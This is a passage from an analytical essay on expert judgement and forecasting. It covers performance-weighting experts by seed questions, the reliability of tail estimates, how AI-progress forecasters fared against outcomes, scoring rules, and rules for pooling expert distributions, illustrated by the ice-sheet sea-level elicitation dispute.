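A fairer comparison would use the real questions, but Colson and Cooke's 2018 review notes that analysts had later observed the quantities of interest in only two of 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, splitting the seed questions into two sets, calculating the weights from one and scoring the pooled forecast on the other. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to use eight for the weights and two for the test, and Colson and Cooke averaged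 the results over all such splits. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored better in 42 of them.

Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had already tried every possible split in 62 studies, most of them older. Colson and Cooke report that weighting did better in 45 of them. The median of the weighted forecast was also closer to the true answer in 74% of 75 million comparisons, but the comparisons overlap so heavily that they amount to far fewer independent tests.

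Other researchers have found less of a difference. In 2008 Robert Clemen reanalysed 14 studies by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it with weights based on the rest. Weighting did better in nine of the studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same technique on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, but the advantage was no longer significant when they expanded the sample to 40.

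Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%, and it lands heads exactly half the time. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one toss that came up tails, the remaining tosses include one more head than tails. The expert who said 80% now gets four times the weight of the other, so the pooled forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only a 32% chance that the removed toss was tails. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about 100 times worse than it should.

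This is a good objection to Clemen's test, and Colson and Cooke add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures disagree with those from the standard software. But the example also shows how sensitive weights can be to a single question when there are few questions. The 2018 ice-sheet panel had this problem. Cooke and colleagues calculated the glaciologists' weights from all 560 possible sets of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 100% across the sets. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the general method, not the particular weights in any one study. The published weights are probably steadier, since Bamber and colleagues used a fixed cut-off that kept eight experts in, and found that dropping any single seed question made little difference.

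In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues note two practical advantages of equal weighting. Individual errors tend to cancel out in a varied group, and equal weighting needs no seed questions, which are expensive to write and tiring to answer. They applied the classical model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef by 58 people in eight groups. Weighting could improve the results, but they found "no a-priori guarantee of improvement". They think seed questions are useful mainly because they let an analyst check which way of combining the judgements performs better, even if it turns out to be equal weighting.

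Cooke and colleagues tested more directly whether some experts are better than others. If differences in scores were just luck, shuffling the answers among the members of a panel should produce equally large differences. They shuffled the answers in each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. By chance, the real panel's average accuracy should have been above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but this happened in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts do consistently better than their colleagues across a set of seed questions, although it doesn't show that the same people would do better on a different kind of question.

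### Narrower ranges are not always better

Weighting experts by performance scores better than weighting them equally in cross-validation, mostly because it produces narrower ranges. Across the 49 studies, the performance-weighted forecasts had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 on questions that had not influenced the weights, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In the earlier group of 33 studies, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts. The combined score multiplies the two measures, so doubling informativeness more than makes up for losing a fifth of the accuracy.

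For many decisions that is a good trade. A health agency choosing between two treatments may learn nothing from a range so wide that either could be better. A coastal planner worried about the worst 5% of outcomes might prefer a wider range, because one that is slightly too narrow could leave out the flood they need to prepare for. The combined score does not account for the greater harm of underestimating a disaster.

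Bamber and Aspinall's earlier ice-sheet panel is also one of the seven studies in Colson and Cooke's cross-validation in which weighting scored lower than equal weighting, in this case by 12%. One small difference proves little, and the test used a simpler version of the weights than analysts usually prefer. But weighting reduced this same panel's 95th percentile from 1,120 mm to 719 mm, and there is only weak evidence that the reduction was an improvement.

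### How little 16 questions reveal about the tail

Seed questions mostly test the middle of an expert's distributions. With 16 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have an average of 0.8 true answers above their 95th percentiles, and a 44% chance of having none. An expert whose 95th percentiles are too low, so that the truth exceeds them 10% of the time instead of 5%, underestimates the risk of an extreme outcome by half. This expert would still have a 51% chance of having no more than one answer above the 95th percentile, compared with 81% for the perfectly calibrated expert. Telling the two apart reliably would take well over a hundred seed questions, which is more than any glaciologist would agree to answer.

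The scoring is also lenient about this kind of mistake. An expert with counts of (0, 7, 6, 3) has had three answers above the 95th percentile, almost four times as many as expected, and still gets an accuracy score of 0.15, far above the cut-off of 0.01 that Bamber and colleagues used. The test also penalizes an expert equally for putting the upper tail too low or the lower tail too high by the same amount. For sea-level rise, the first mistake is more serious because it could leave a city open to flooding, while the second might lead it to build more defences than it needs.

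The score also does not depend on how far the true value lies above an expert's 95th percentile. If that percentile is 100 mm, true values of 101 mm and 1,000 mm count the same. Two experts can have identical scores but completely different views about the worst 1% of cases, and their answers to the seed questions would not show the difference.

### From recent measurements to 2100

Seed questions concern quantities that people can already measure, unlike the collapse of West Antarctica. Hanea and Nane say that one of the main assumptions of the classical model is that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones.

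There is some reason to believe that experts' scores on questions with known answers predict how well they judge uncertainty about the future. Overconfidence may be partly a habit, and someone whose ranges miss ten of 16 answers about familiar glaciers probably hasn't found the right range for an ice sheet in 2100. But if scores on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't predict scores in glaciology, then skill at judging uncertainty depends on the subject. It may not carry over from a year of snowfall to a century of ice flow.

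Skill at one kind of question doesn't seem to carry over to other kinds on the same subject. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which people who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly those quantities depended on one another. Bamber and colleagues asked glaciologists for both kinds of judgment, but scored them only on percentiles and used the resulting weights for both.

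Seed questions are also unlikely to reveal an error about the future that the whole field shares, such as the panel's possible overconfidence in the ice-cliff hypothesis. Experts who gave excellent ranges for recent measurements could have made the same error, and their good scores would then have given a wrong estimate more weight. Seed questions are better for identifying experts whose ranges are far too narrow than for identifying the one expert who is right about 2100.

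ESPAI doesn't test its respondents, and Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to a large number of experts. AI forecasting panels come closer to scoring experts on known answers when they include superforecasters. Colson and Cooke compare selecting superforecasters to giving the other 98% of tournament participants a weight of zero. Organisers could also use resolved AI forecasting questions as seeds, but these would differ more from the target questions than the glaciologists' seeds did. A glacier's recent ice loss and the collapse of an ice sheet are governed by the same physics. A researcher who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores has shown some understanding of technical progress, but much less of how governments, companies or criminals would use the systems, or whether people could keep control of them.

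## Testing AI forecasters against what happened

ESPAI gives every respondent the same weight, and AI Impacts has no accuracy scores that would justify weighting them differently. A record of past forecasts about AI could provide those scores. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so that people who have been accurate tend to remain accurate. Their own data came from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. The record for AI is much smaller, but enough forecasts can now be checked to show in which direction people erred and whether the accurate forecasters view the risk differently.

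### Tournament forecasts from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports how much probability the two groups had given to four AI results that then occurred:

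| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many different events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them should happen. But the errors in the four rows are not independent, because language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to get all four wrong.

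The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI questions alone therefore don't show that the experts were better forecasters. Over all the resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below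 the median participant.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

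The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore probably have left the central estimate of AI risk about where it was. This doesn't show that both sides of the argument are equally right, because accuracy on 38 questions, many of them about hydrogen or weapons treaties, may be a poor measure of who understands AI.

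### Forecasts over one or two years

The XPT's forecasters weren't the first to underestimate AI progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. Scores again came in higher than forecast, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes his finding that results landed in "the far right tail" of the predicted distributions. The same review reports that by the second year machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters did.

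More recent one-year forecasts have done better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how 2025 would end:

| Quantity | Near the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
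| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some participants also gave ranges that were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did contain it, compared with about 65% of those for revenue and public concern. These figures pool counts published by Epoch AI. Participants could extend a benchmark's past trend, but they had less evidence for forecasting company revenue or voters' concerns. With only seven outcomes, one unusual year could also have produced this difference.

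The sample was far from typical. Half the participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" results such as human extinction. Even so, their revenue forecasts were about half the true figure. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy had little relation to longer-term views.

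LEAP was built so that its forecasts could be checked against what happened. Its panellists answer five or six questions in a typical month, and some questions resolve within the year. In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours. The record can only rise from there, so all three medians will probably prove too low.

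ESPAI's milestones can also be checked, though more roughly. In 2016, respondents expected machines to write high-school essays by about 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that in mid-2022 respondents still thought machines were years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily googled questions better than an expert. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Whether its essays met the survey's standard at once is a matter of judgement, since nobody had agreed in advance who would mark them, but the 2022 forecast was plainly too late.

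AI Impacts could use these old answers to check each respondent's calibration as well as the group's, because each respondent gave three points per milestone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* mentions that researchers have already matched some people's answers across rounds of this kind of survey. A team could determine which milestones have passed, score the respondents of 2016 and 2022, and see whether the more accurate ones gave different figures for catastrophe. These would be the first scores for ESPAI, but they would be crude, because there would be few milestones per person and most of the milestones that have passed share a cause.

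### Being wrong about speed and being wrong about harm

It is tempting to reason that forecasters who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated AI risk. To see how far that follows, split the risk by 2100 into two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given very capable AI)

Benchmark results are mainly evidence about the first factor. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project already put that factor at about 90%, so raising it to 100% would increase their estimate of the risk by only a ninth. The rest of their disagreement with the worried group was about the second factor, which mathematics olympiad results can't test.

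Speed could still affect the second factor. If very capable systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2070, governments and developers have 40 fewer years to learn how to control them. Errors about speed also matter much more for estimates with early deadlines, because someone who thought such systems couldn't exist by 2030 had a good reason to put the risk by 2030 near zero. So superforecasters' errors on the benchmarks are a reason for them to raise their risk estimates, especially for the next decade, but they don't show by how much.

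The 2025 survey's questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings come closest to testing forecasts about harm. Epoch AI reports that the median participant gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many participants had doubted that a model could give a novice much help in making such a weapon. They did better on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, where they gave 60% and 65% chances to rating increases that also happened.

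Even these ratings cover only what a model could help someone do. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a model would help a novice make a weapon may still misjudge how many novices will try or how many the police will catch. The survey had no question about how many people AI-assisted attacks or accidents would kill or injure. On the one question about society's reaction, the participants overestimated public concern by a factor of about three, so forecasts about AI do not always err on the low side.

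### Paying people to predict one another

Organisers who can wait for the answer usually reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. In the simplest version, someone who gives an event probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 20%. Reporting 20% brings an expected penalty of

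0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by reporting 20%. Reporting 5% would raise the expected score to 0.18, and 40% would raise it to 0.20. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and adds prizes based on scoring rules of this type. ESPAI's $50 payment did not depend on how carefully people answered.

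No rule of this kind can reward a forecast about 2100 within the forecaster's career. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions won't resolve for years. One of their five categories is intersubjective measures, which compare a person's answers with other people's. The XPT's reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the group's forecasts, is one such measure. The rationale is that a well-informed group's median tends to be near the truth, so predicting the median takes much the same work as predicting the event.

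Reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts, fails when the group shares an error. A participant in 2022 who gave AI a 60% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 would have beaten nearly everyone when scored on the actual result. Under reciprocal scoring, the same participant would have scored terribly if they had expected the others to give similar forecasts. They could still have done well if they knew the others didn't expect gold and kept the two forecasts separate, but that score would have reflected skill at predicting the other participants' forecasts rather than AI progress.

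The XPT data suggest that predicting peers and predicting events are different skills. Participants who predicted their peers well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, whereas those who predicted events well gave about the same estimates as everyone else. Weighting participants by their reciprocal scores would have lowered the tournament's estimate of AI risk, but the questions that have since resolved do not support that change.

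### When a share of panellists became a probability

Another difficulty for LEAP is that the panel itself resolves some questions. In its first round, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. Reasonable people may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute chose to settle the question by polling its panellists in 2030. It asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match.

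The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. When released on 10 November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported this as a 23% chance of a world most like the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that the experts had predicted a share of votes. Expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

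The difference can be large. One expert might be sure that the panel will be unanimous and right, and give rapid progress a 23% chance. The expected share of panellists choosing it is then 23%. Another might give rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expect 80% of panellists to choose it if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

The two experts give the same number even though their views of the future differ more than fourfold. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability instead. The average would then mix two kinds of answer that nobody can separate.

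One co-author of the report at first defended the probabilities, arguing that the method relied on the wisdom of the crowd and let the institute offer rewards on a question where it otherwise couldn't. By 2 December the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction affected one of LEAP's many questions, most of which resolve from outside data. But that question was the closest to one about how fast AI would change the world, so readers were most likely to repeat its number.

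The new wording doesn't address another of Bouchard's complaints. The slow scenario already included household robots that make coffee and AI that handles about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs. Placing that much progress at the bottom of the scale may have led people to regard it as the minimum. The same report author replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

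A later LEAP question avoids this confusion while keeping the panel as judge. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. This is the probability of an event that either occurs or doesn't, but the event is a vote, so panellists have to allow for the chance that the majority will be wrong.

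### A seed set for AI

An organiser who wanted to score AI experts as Bamber and colleagues scored glaciologists would need questions with numerical answers due within months. Much of the raw material exists already. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the successor to the 2025 survey, covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. A seed set for catastrophic risk would also need incidents and policy. It might include questions like these:

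| Subject | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The longest software task that METR finds a model can complete with 80% success by 30 June | One new model can move many answers at once |
| Uplift | In a trial about to report, how many more novices complete a hacking exercise with a model than without | Few trials exist, and some results stay private |
| Adoption | Three named companies' combined annualised revenue in September | Staff may know the figure |
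| Incidents | Cases added to a named public database this quarter in which an AI system contributed to a death | Reporting varies, and AI's part is often unclear |
| Policy | Serious-incident reports that a named regulator says it received this half-year | The regulator may change its definition |

The 2025 survey shows how easily such questions go wrong. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April, so Epoch AI could not resolve the question about it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. The starting figure for FrontierMath came from OpenAI's tests and the final one from Epoch AI's, which tend to give somewhat lower scores. The starting figure for the revenue question was already months old. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores higher than its tasks appear to allow. Organisers can prevent most of these problems by specifying in advance the source, the version,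 the date and what happens if the source disappears.

Correlation between the questions is harder to deal with. The classical model's accuracy score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but the release of one strong AI model could raise scores on every benchmark in the set. If the errors on 20 questions have a correlation of 0.3, their average contains about as much information as three independent questions. Someone could then earn a high weight by being right once, about the general pace of progress. Including questions about court cases, insurance losses or hospital purchases would reduce the problem, as would spreading the questions over several periods.

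The organiser should also compare everyone's forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the trend, which beat most participants in the XPT. Seed questions about quantities that change smoothly would mostly reward extrapolation. Questions are more useful when an expert has some reason to expect the trend to change.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly so that analysts can learn which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight on distant questions. LEAP is well placed to try this, since its panellists answer questions about both near and distant dates. A record of accurate forecasts about incidents and policy would be more persuasive than one about benchmarks, because it would cover some of the steps between a capable system and a disaster.

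### Why extinction can't be a seed question

Scoring doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2030 and another gives 10%. If humanity survives, the squared penalties are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the first forecaster wins. If it doesn't, nobody is left to calculate them. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score whenever scores can be calculated, so a forecaster who cares only about winning should say zero.

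If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, 78 years after the XPT, that will still provide almost no evidence about whether the tournament's AI specialists or its superforecasters were right. The specialists put the chance of AI causing extinction by then at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so they gave the opposite outcome chances of 97% and 99.62%. The second is only 1.03 times the first.

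An organiser could instead test people on several hundred unrelated events that each seem to have about a 1% chance. About three in 300 should happen, so someone who gave them all 0.1% would look overconfident. This would measure how well a person handles small probabilities, but that skill may not carry over from bank failures and freak storms to the loss of control over AI. Using a year of snowfall to judge forecasts of ice-sheet collapse raises the same doubt.

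People who build quantitative models of AI risk face the same obstacle. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, describes calibration against ground truth as a "key unresolved challenge" for language models that stand in for human experts. It also makes the point about AI risk models more generally. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe that way, and such models are built to help prevent the events that would supply the data.

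They suggest testing the parts of a risk model that can be tested. A model of AI-assisted hacking has to assume how much a novice gains from using a language model, and a randomised trial can measure that gain. Experts could write down their ranges for it before the results are released. If the result fell outside most of those ranges, the organisers would have evidence that most of the experts had misjudged the gain. The probabilities that attackers would try and that defences would fail would still rest on judgement.

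## Combining many answers into one estimate

A government that asks ten experts for the probability of a disaster usually wants a single number. The experts could agree on a figure among themselves, but most organisers combine the answers with a formula. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) calls this mathematical aggregation. The choice of formula can make the result several times higher or lower, especially when the event is unlikely and a few experts disagree strongly with the rest.

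### Combining single probabilities

Suppose eight of the ten experts put the probability at 1%, one at 10% and one at 50%. Three common rules for combining their answers give different estimates.

- The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two when the number of experts is even. Here it is 1%.
- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number: (8 × 1% + 10% + 50%)/10 = 6.8%.
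- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The analyst multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and turns the result back into a probability:

((1/99)⁸ × 1/9 × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0203, and 0.0203/1.0203 ≈ 2.0%

If eight of ten experts say 1%, one says 10% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.8%. The median ignores how far the other answers lie from the middle, so it would still be 1% if four of the ten experts were certain of disaster. The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The expert who said 50% contributes 5 of the 6.8 percentage points, and the eight who said 1% contribute 0.8 between them.

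Differences between small probabilities also hardly affect the mean. If one of the eight changed their answer from 1% to one in a million, the mean would fall only to 6.7%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.0% to 0.8%. If that expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other nine said. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean's sensitivity appealing in theory, but only where extreme answers should be taken at face value. Someone who writes "one in a million" may know something the others don't, or may just be overconfident.

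If you picked one of the ten experts at random and adopted their view, your overall chance of a disaster would be the mean, 6.8%. The mean is therefore the natural choice for someone who considers each expert equally likely to be right. The median describes a typical expert's view, not the probability of the event.

### Combining whole distributions

Glaciologists give ranges, so the analyst has to combine whole distributions. A linear pool averages the probabilities the experts give to each possible sea level. Quantile averaging instead averages the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately.

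Two hypothetical experts forecast sea-level rise as normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 cm. One distribution is centred on 40 cm and the other on 120 cm.

| Forecast (cm) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 24 | 40 | 56 |
| Expert B | 104 | 120 | 136 |
| Quantile average | 64 | 80 | 96 |
| Linear pool | 27 | 80 | 133 |

The quantile average is another normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, centred halfway between the two experts' distributions. It is as narrow as each of theirs, even though theirs barely overlap. Its 90% range runs from 64 to 96 cm, but each expert gives less than a 1% chance that the true value lies in that range.

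The linear pool gives a 5% chance to values above its 95th percentile. Expert A gives practically no chance to anything above 100 cm, so expert B, who has half the weight, must give those values a 10% chance. The pool's 95th percentile is therefore the 90th percentile of B's distribution, which is 120 + 1.28 × 10, or about 133 cm.

A city considering a sea wall designed for a 1 m rise would get very different estimates of the risk from these two rules. The linear pool puts the chance of a higher rise at 49%, and the quantile average puts it at 2%.

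Bamber and colleagues used the linear pool in 2018 and warned in their instructions, in capital letters, against averaging quantiles. But Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both methods give the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. They argue that the quantile average can be the better forecast even when the linear pool is already overconfident. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that linear pools can be too spread out.

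The better way to combine experts' answers depends on why they disagree. If two surveyors measure a building as 40 m and 42 m tall, their errors are probably random. The true height may well lie between the two figures, and averaging them removes some of the error. But if one glaciologist expects ice cliffs to collapse and another doesn't, there may be no reason to expect an outcome halfway between their forecasts. The truth is more likely to be near one of them, and a planner needs to allow for both.

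The linear pool has its own weakness in the tail, because a small panel's 95th percentile can depend on one person. If one of ten equally weighted experts gives a distribution that lies entirely above the other nine, that expert accounts for the top 10% of the pooled probability, and the pool's 95th percentile is that expert's median. Replacing that expert with someone more typical could halve the figure.

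### The dispute over the 2013 ice-sheet elicitation

Bamber and Aspinall's 2013 elicitation led to a public argument about these choices. Thirteen of the 26 experts they approached responded. For each of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, the experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for how fast that ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100. Weighting the experts by performance gave West Antarctica a median of 1.56 mm a year and a 95th percentile of 16.94 mm a year.

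Bamber and Aspinall used these rates to calculate a total for 2010–2100, which they had not asked the experts to estimate. They fitted a curve to each ice sheet's three percentiles, made assumptions about how the ice sheets were correlated, and assumed that the combined rate would increase linearly from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. The published 95th percentile of 84 cm corresponds to a rate of about 18 mm a year by 2100.

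*How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015) examined how much these steps mattered. Bamber and Aspinall had used log-normal curves, which have a long upper tail and a lowest possible value. The experts had not been asked for a lowest value, so the curve fitting had to supply one. When de Vries and van de Wal chose the minimum that made each curve pass exactly through its three percentiles, the 95th percentile for the total rose to 117 cm. When they set the minimum at −3 mm a year for every ice sheet, it fell to 70 cm. Changing the minimum moved the 95th percentile by almost half a metre because stretching the lower end of a log-normal curve also changes the shape of its upper end.

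Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017), in *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses*, found a smaller effect of the same kind. They took a published range for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, 12.8 to 61.9 cm, and fitted three distributions of different shapes to it. After they combined each with a simple ice-sheet model, the 95th percentile was 59 cm for a flat distribution, 55 cm for a normal one and 48 cm for a beta distribution weighted towards the lower end.

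De Vries and van de Wal also objected to the weighting, which in their view hid how much the experts disagreed. They proposed an alternative that treated all the experts as equals:

1. For each ice sheet, fit a smooth curve to all the experts' low estimates, another to their medians and another to their high estimates. They called these "consensus distributions".
2. Draw one value from each curve and fit a distribution through the three.
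3. Add up the three ice sheets, using Bamber and Aspinall's correlations and straight-line increase.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and report the middle result for each percentile along with the spread around it.

This gave a 95th percentile of 53 cm, with half of the results between 38 and 77 cm. The median rose from 29 to 35 cm. The spread was narrow for the low percentiles and wide for the high ones, which de Vries and van de Wal considered an important finding in itself. They wrote that where experts differ this much, saying "we do not know" is not far from the truth.

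In their reply, *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) first corrected De Vries and van de Wal's claim that the weights took account of how the experts rated their own expertise. The questionnaire did collect self-ratings, but the analysis used only the scores from the test questions to set the weights.

Their main objection was that the consensus distribution was an unusual way of averaging quantiles. If the curve fitting minimised squared errors, as they assumed, the fitted value for each percentile would be the plain average of the experts' answers. They then showed what this does to the experts' densities, which measure how much probability lies near each value. If f and g are two experts' densities at their own r-th percentiles, the density of the quantile average at its r-th percentile is

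2/(1/f + 1/g)

When two experts' quantiles are averaged with equal weight, the combined density at each percentile is the harmonic mean of their densities at that percentile. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. For 0.01 and 0.99, it is about 0.02. Because the formula compares densities at the same percentile, not at the same sea level, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke oversimplified when they concluded that a region to which one expert gives little support will tend to get little support overall. If two experts give narrow normal distributions centred far apart, the quantile average puts nearly all its probability between them, where both experts put almost none.

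Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke's evidence from past studies is stronger than this explanation. They applied quantile averaging to the test questions from 33 expert panels. A statistical test would reject the hypothesis that the averaged forecast was accurate at the 5% level for 18 panels, and at the 0.1% level for nine of those. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2023) extended the comparison to 49 studies. Quantile averages failed at the 5% level in 28 of them, while linear pools failed in three with performance weights and in two with equal weights.

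The reply also claims that advocates of quantile averaging, including Lichtendahl and his co-authors, did not check it on real expert data. That seems unfair to Lichtendahl's paper, which used professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. Still, a method that works well for economists, who share the same statistics and revise their forecasts every few months, can work badly for specialists who disagree about how ice breaks.

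De Vries and van de Wal (2016), in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall and R. M. Cooke*, accepted that "consensus distribution" was a poor name and said they did not wish to dispute the classical model, but they held to their other criticisms. Only five of the 13 experts had received more than a negligible weight, which they thought too few to represent "the experts". They also pointed out that the organisers could have asked the panel for the total rise as well as the rates, then checked whether the calculated total matched.

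They added that they couldn't reproduce the published results from the published answers. Even the equally weighted figures, which they took to be "a simple arithmetic mean" of the experts' estimates, did not match. This may be the same disagreement again. The classical model averages distributions, and the percentiles of an averaged distribution generally differ from the average of the percentiles, so a mismatch is expected, although the tables may also have contained errors.

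Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke have the better case on the choice of pooling rule. De Vries and van de Wal's 53 cm is roughly a typical expert's 95th percentile. A planner who mistook it for a level that the sea has a 5% chance of exceeding could badly underestimate the danger. Their band of 38 to 77 cm preserves some of the disagreement, but people who quote a study tend to leave out the band. De Vries and van de Wal also both removed the weights and combined the answers percentile by percentile, so the fall from 84 to 53 cm can't be attributed to removing the weights alone.

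But their criticism of the curve fitting holds under any pooling rule. The result can move from 70 to 117 cm without any expert changing an answer, so it should not be quoted to the nearest centimetre.

In the 2018 elicitation, Bamber and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking for each process's cumulative contribution by a given date, so nobody had to assume how the rates would change over time. They also replaced the log-normal curves with a rule meant to add as little as possible to the experts' answers. For each quantity, they used a background range extending 10% beyond the lowest and highest answers, as in the scoring. Within that range, they spread each expert's probability evenly between adjacent percentiles, and between the outer percentiles and the ends of the range.

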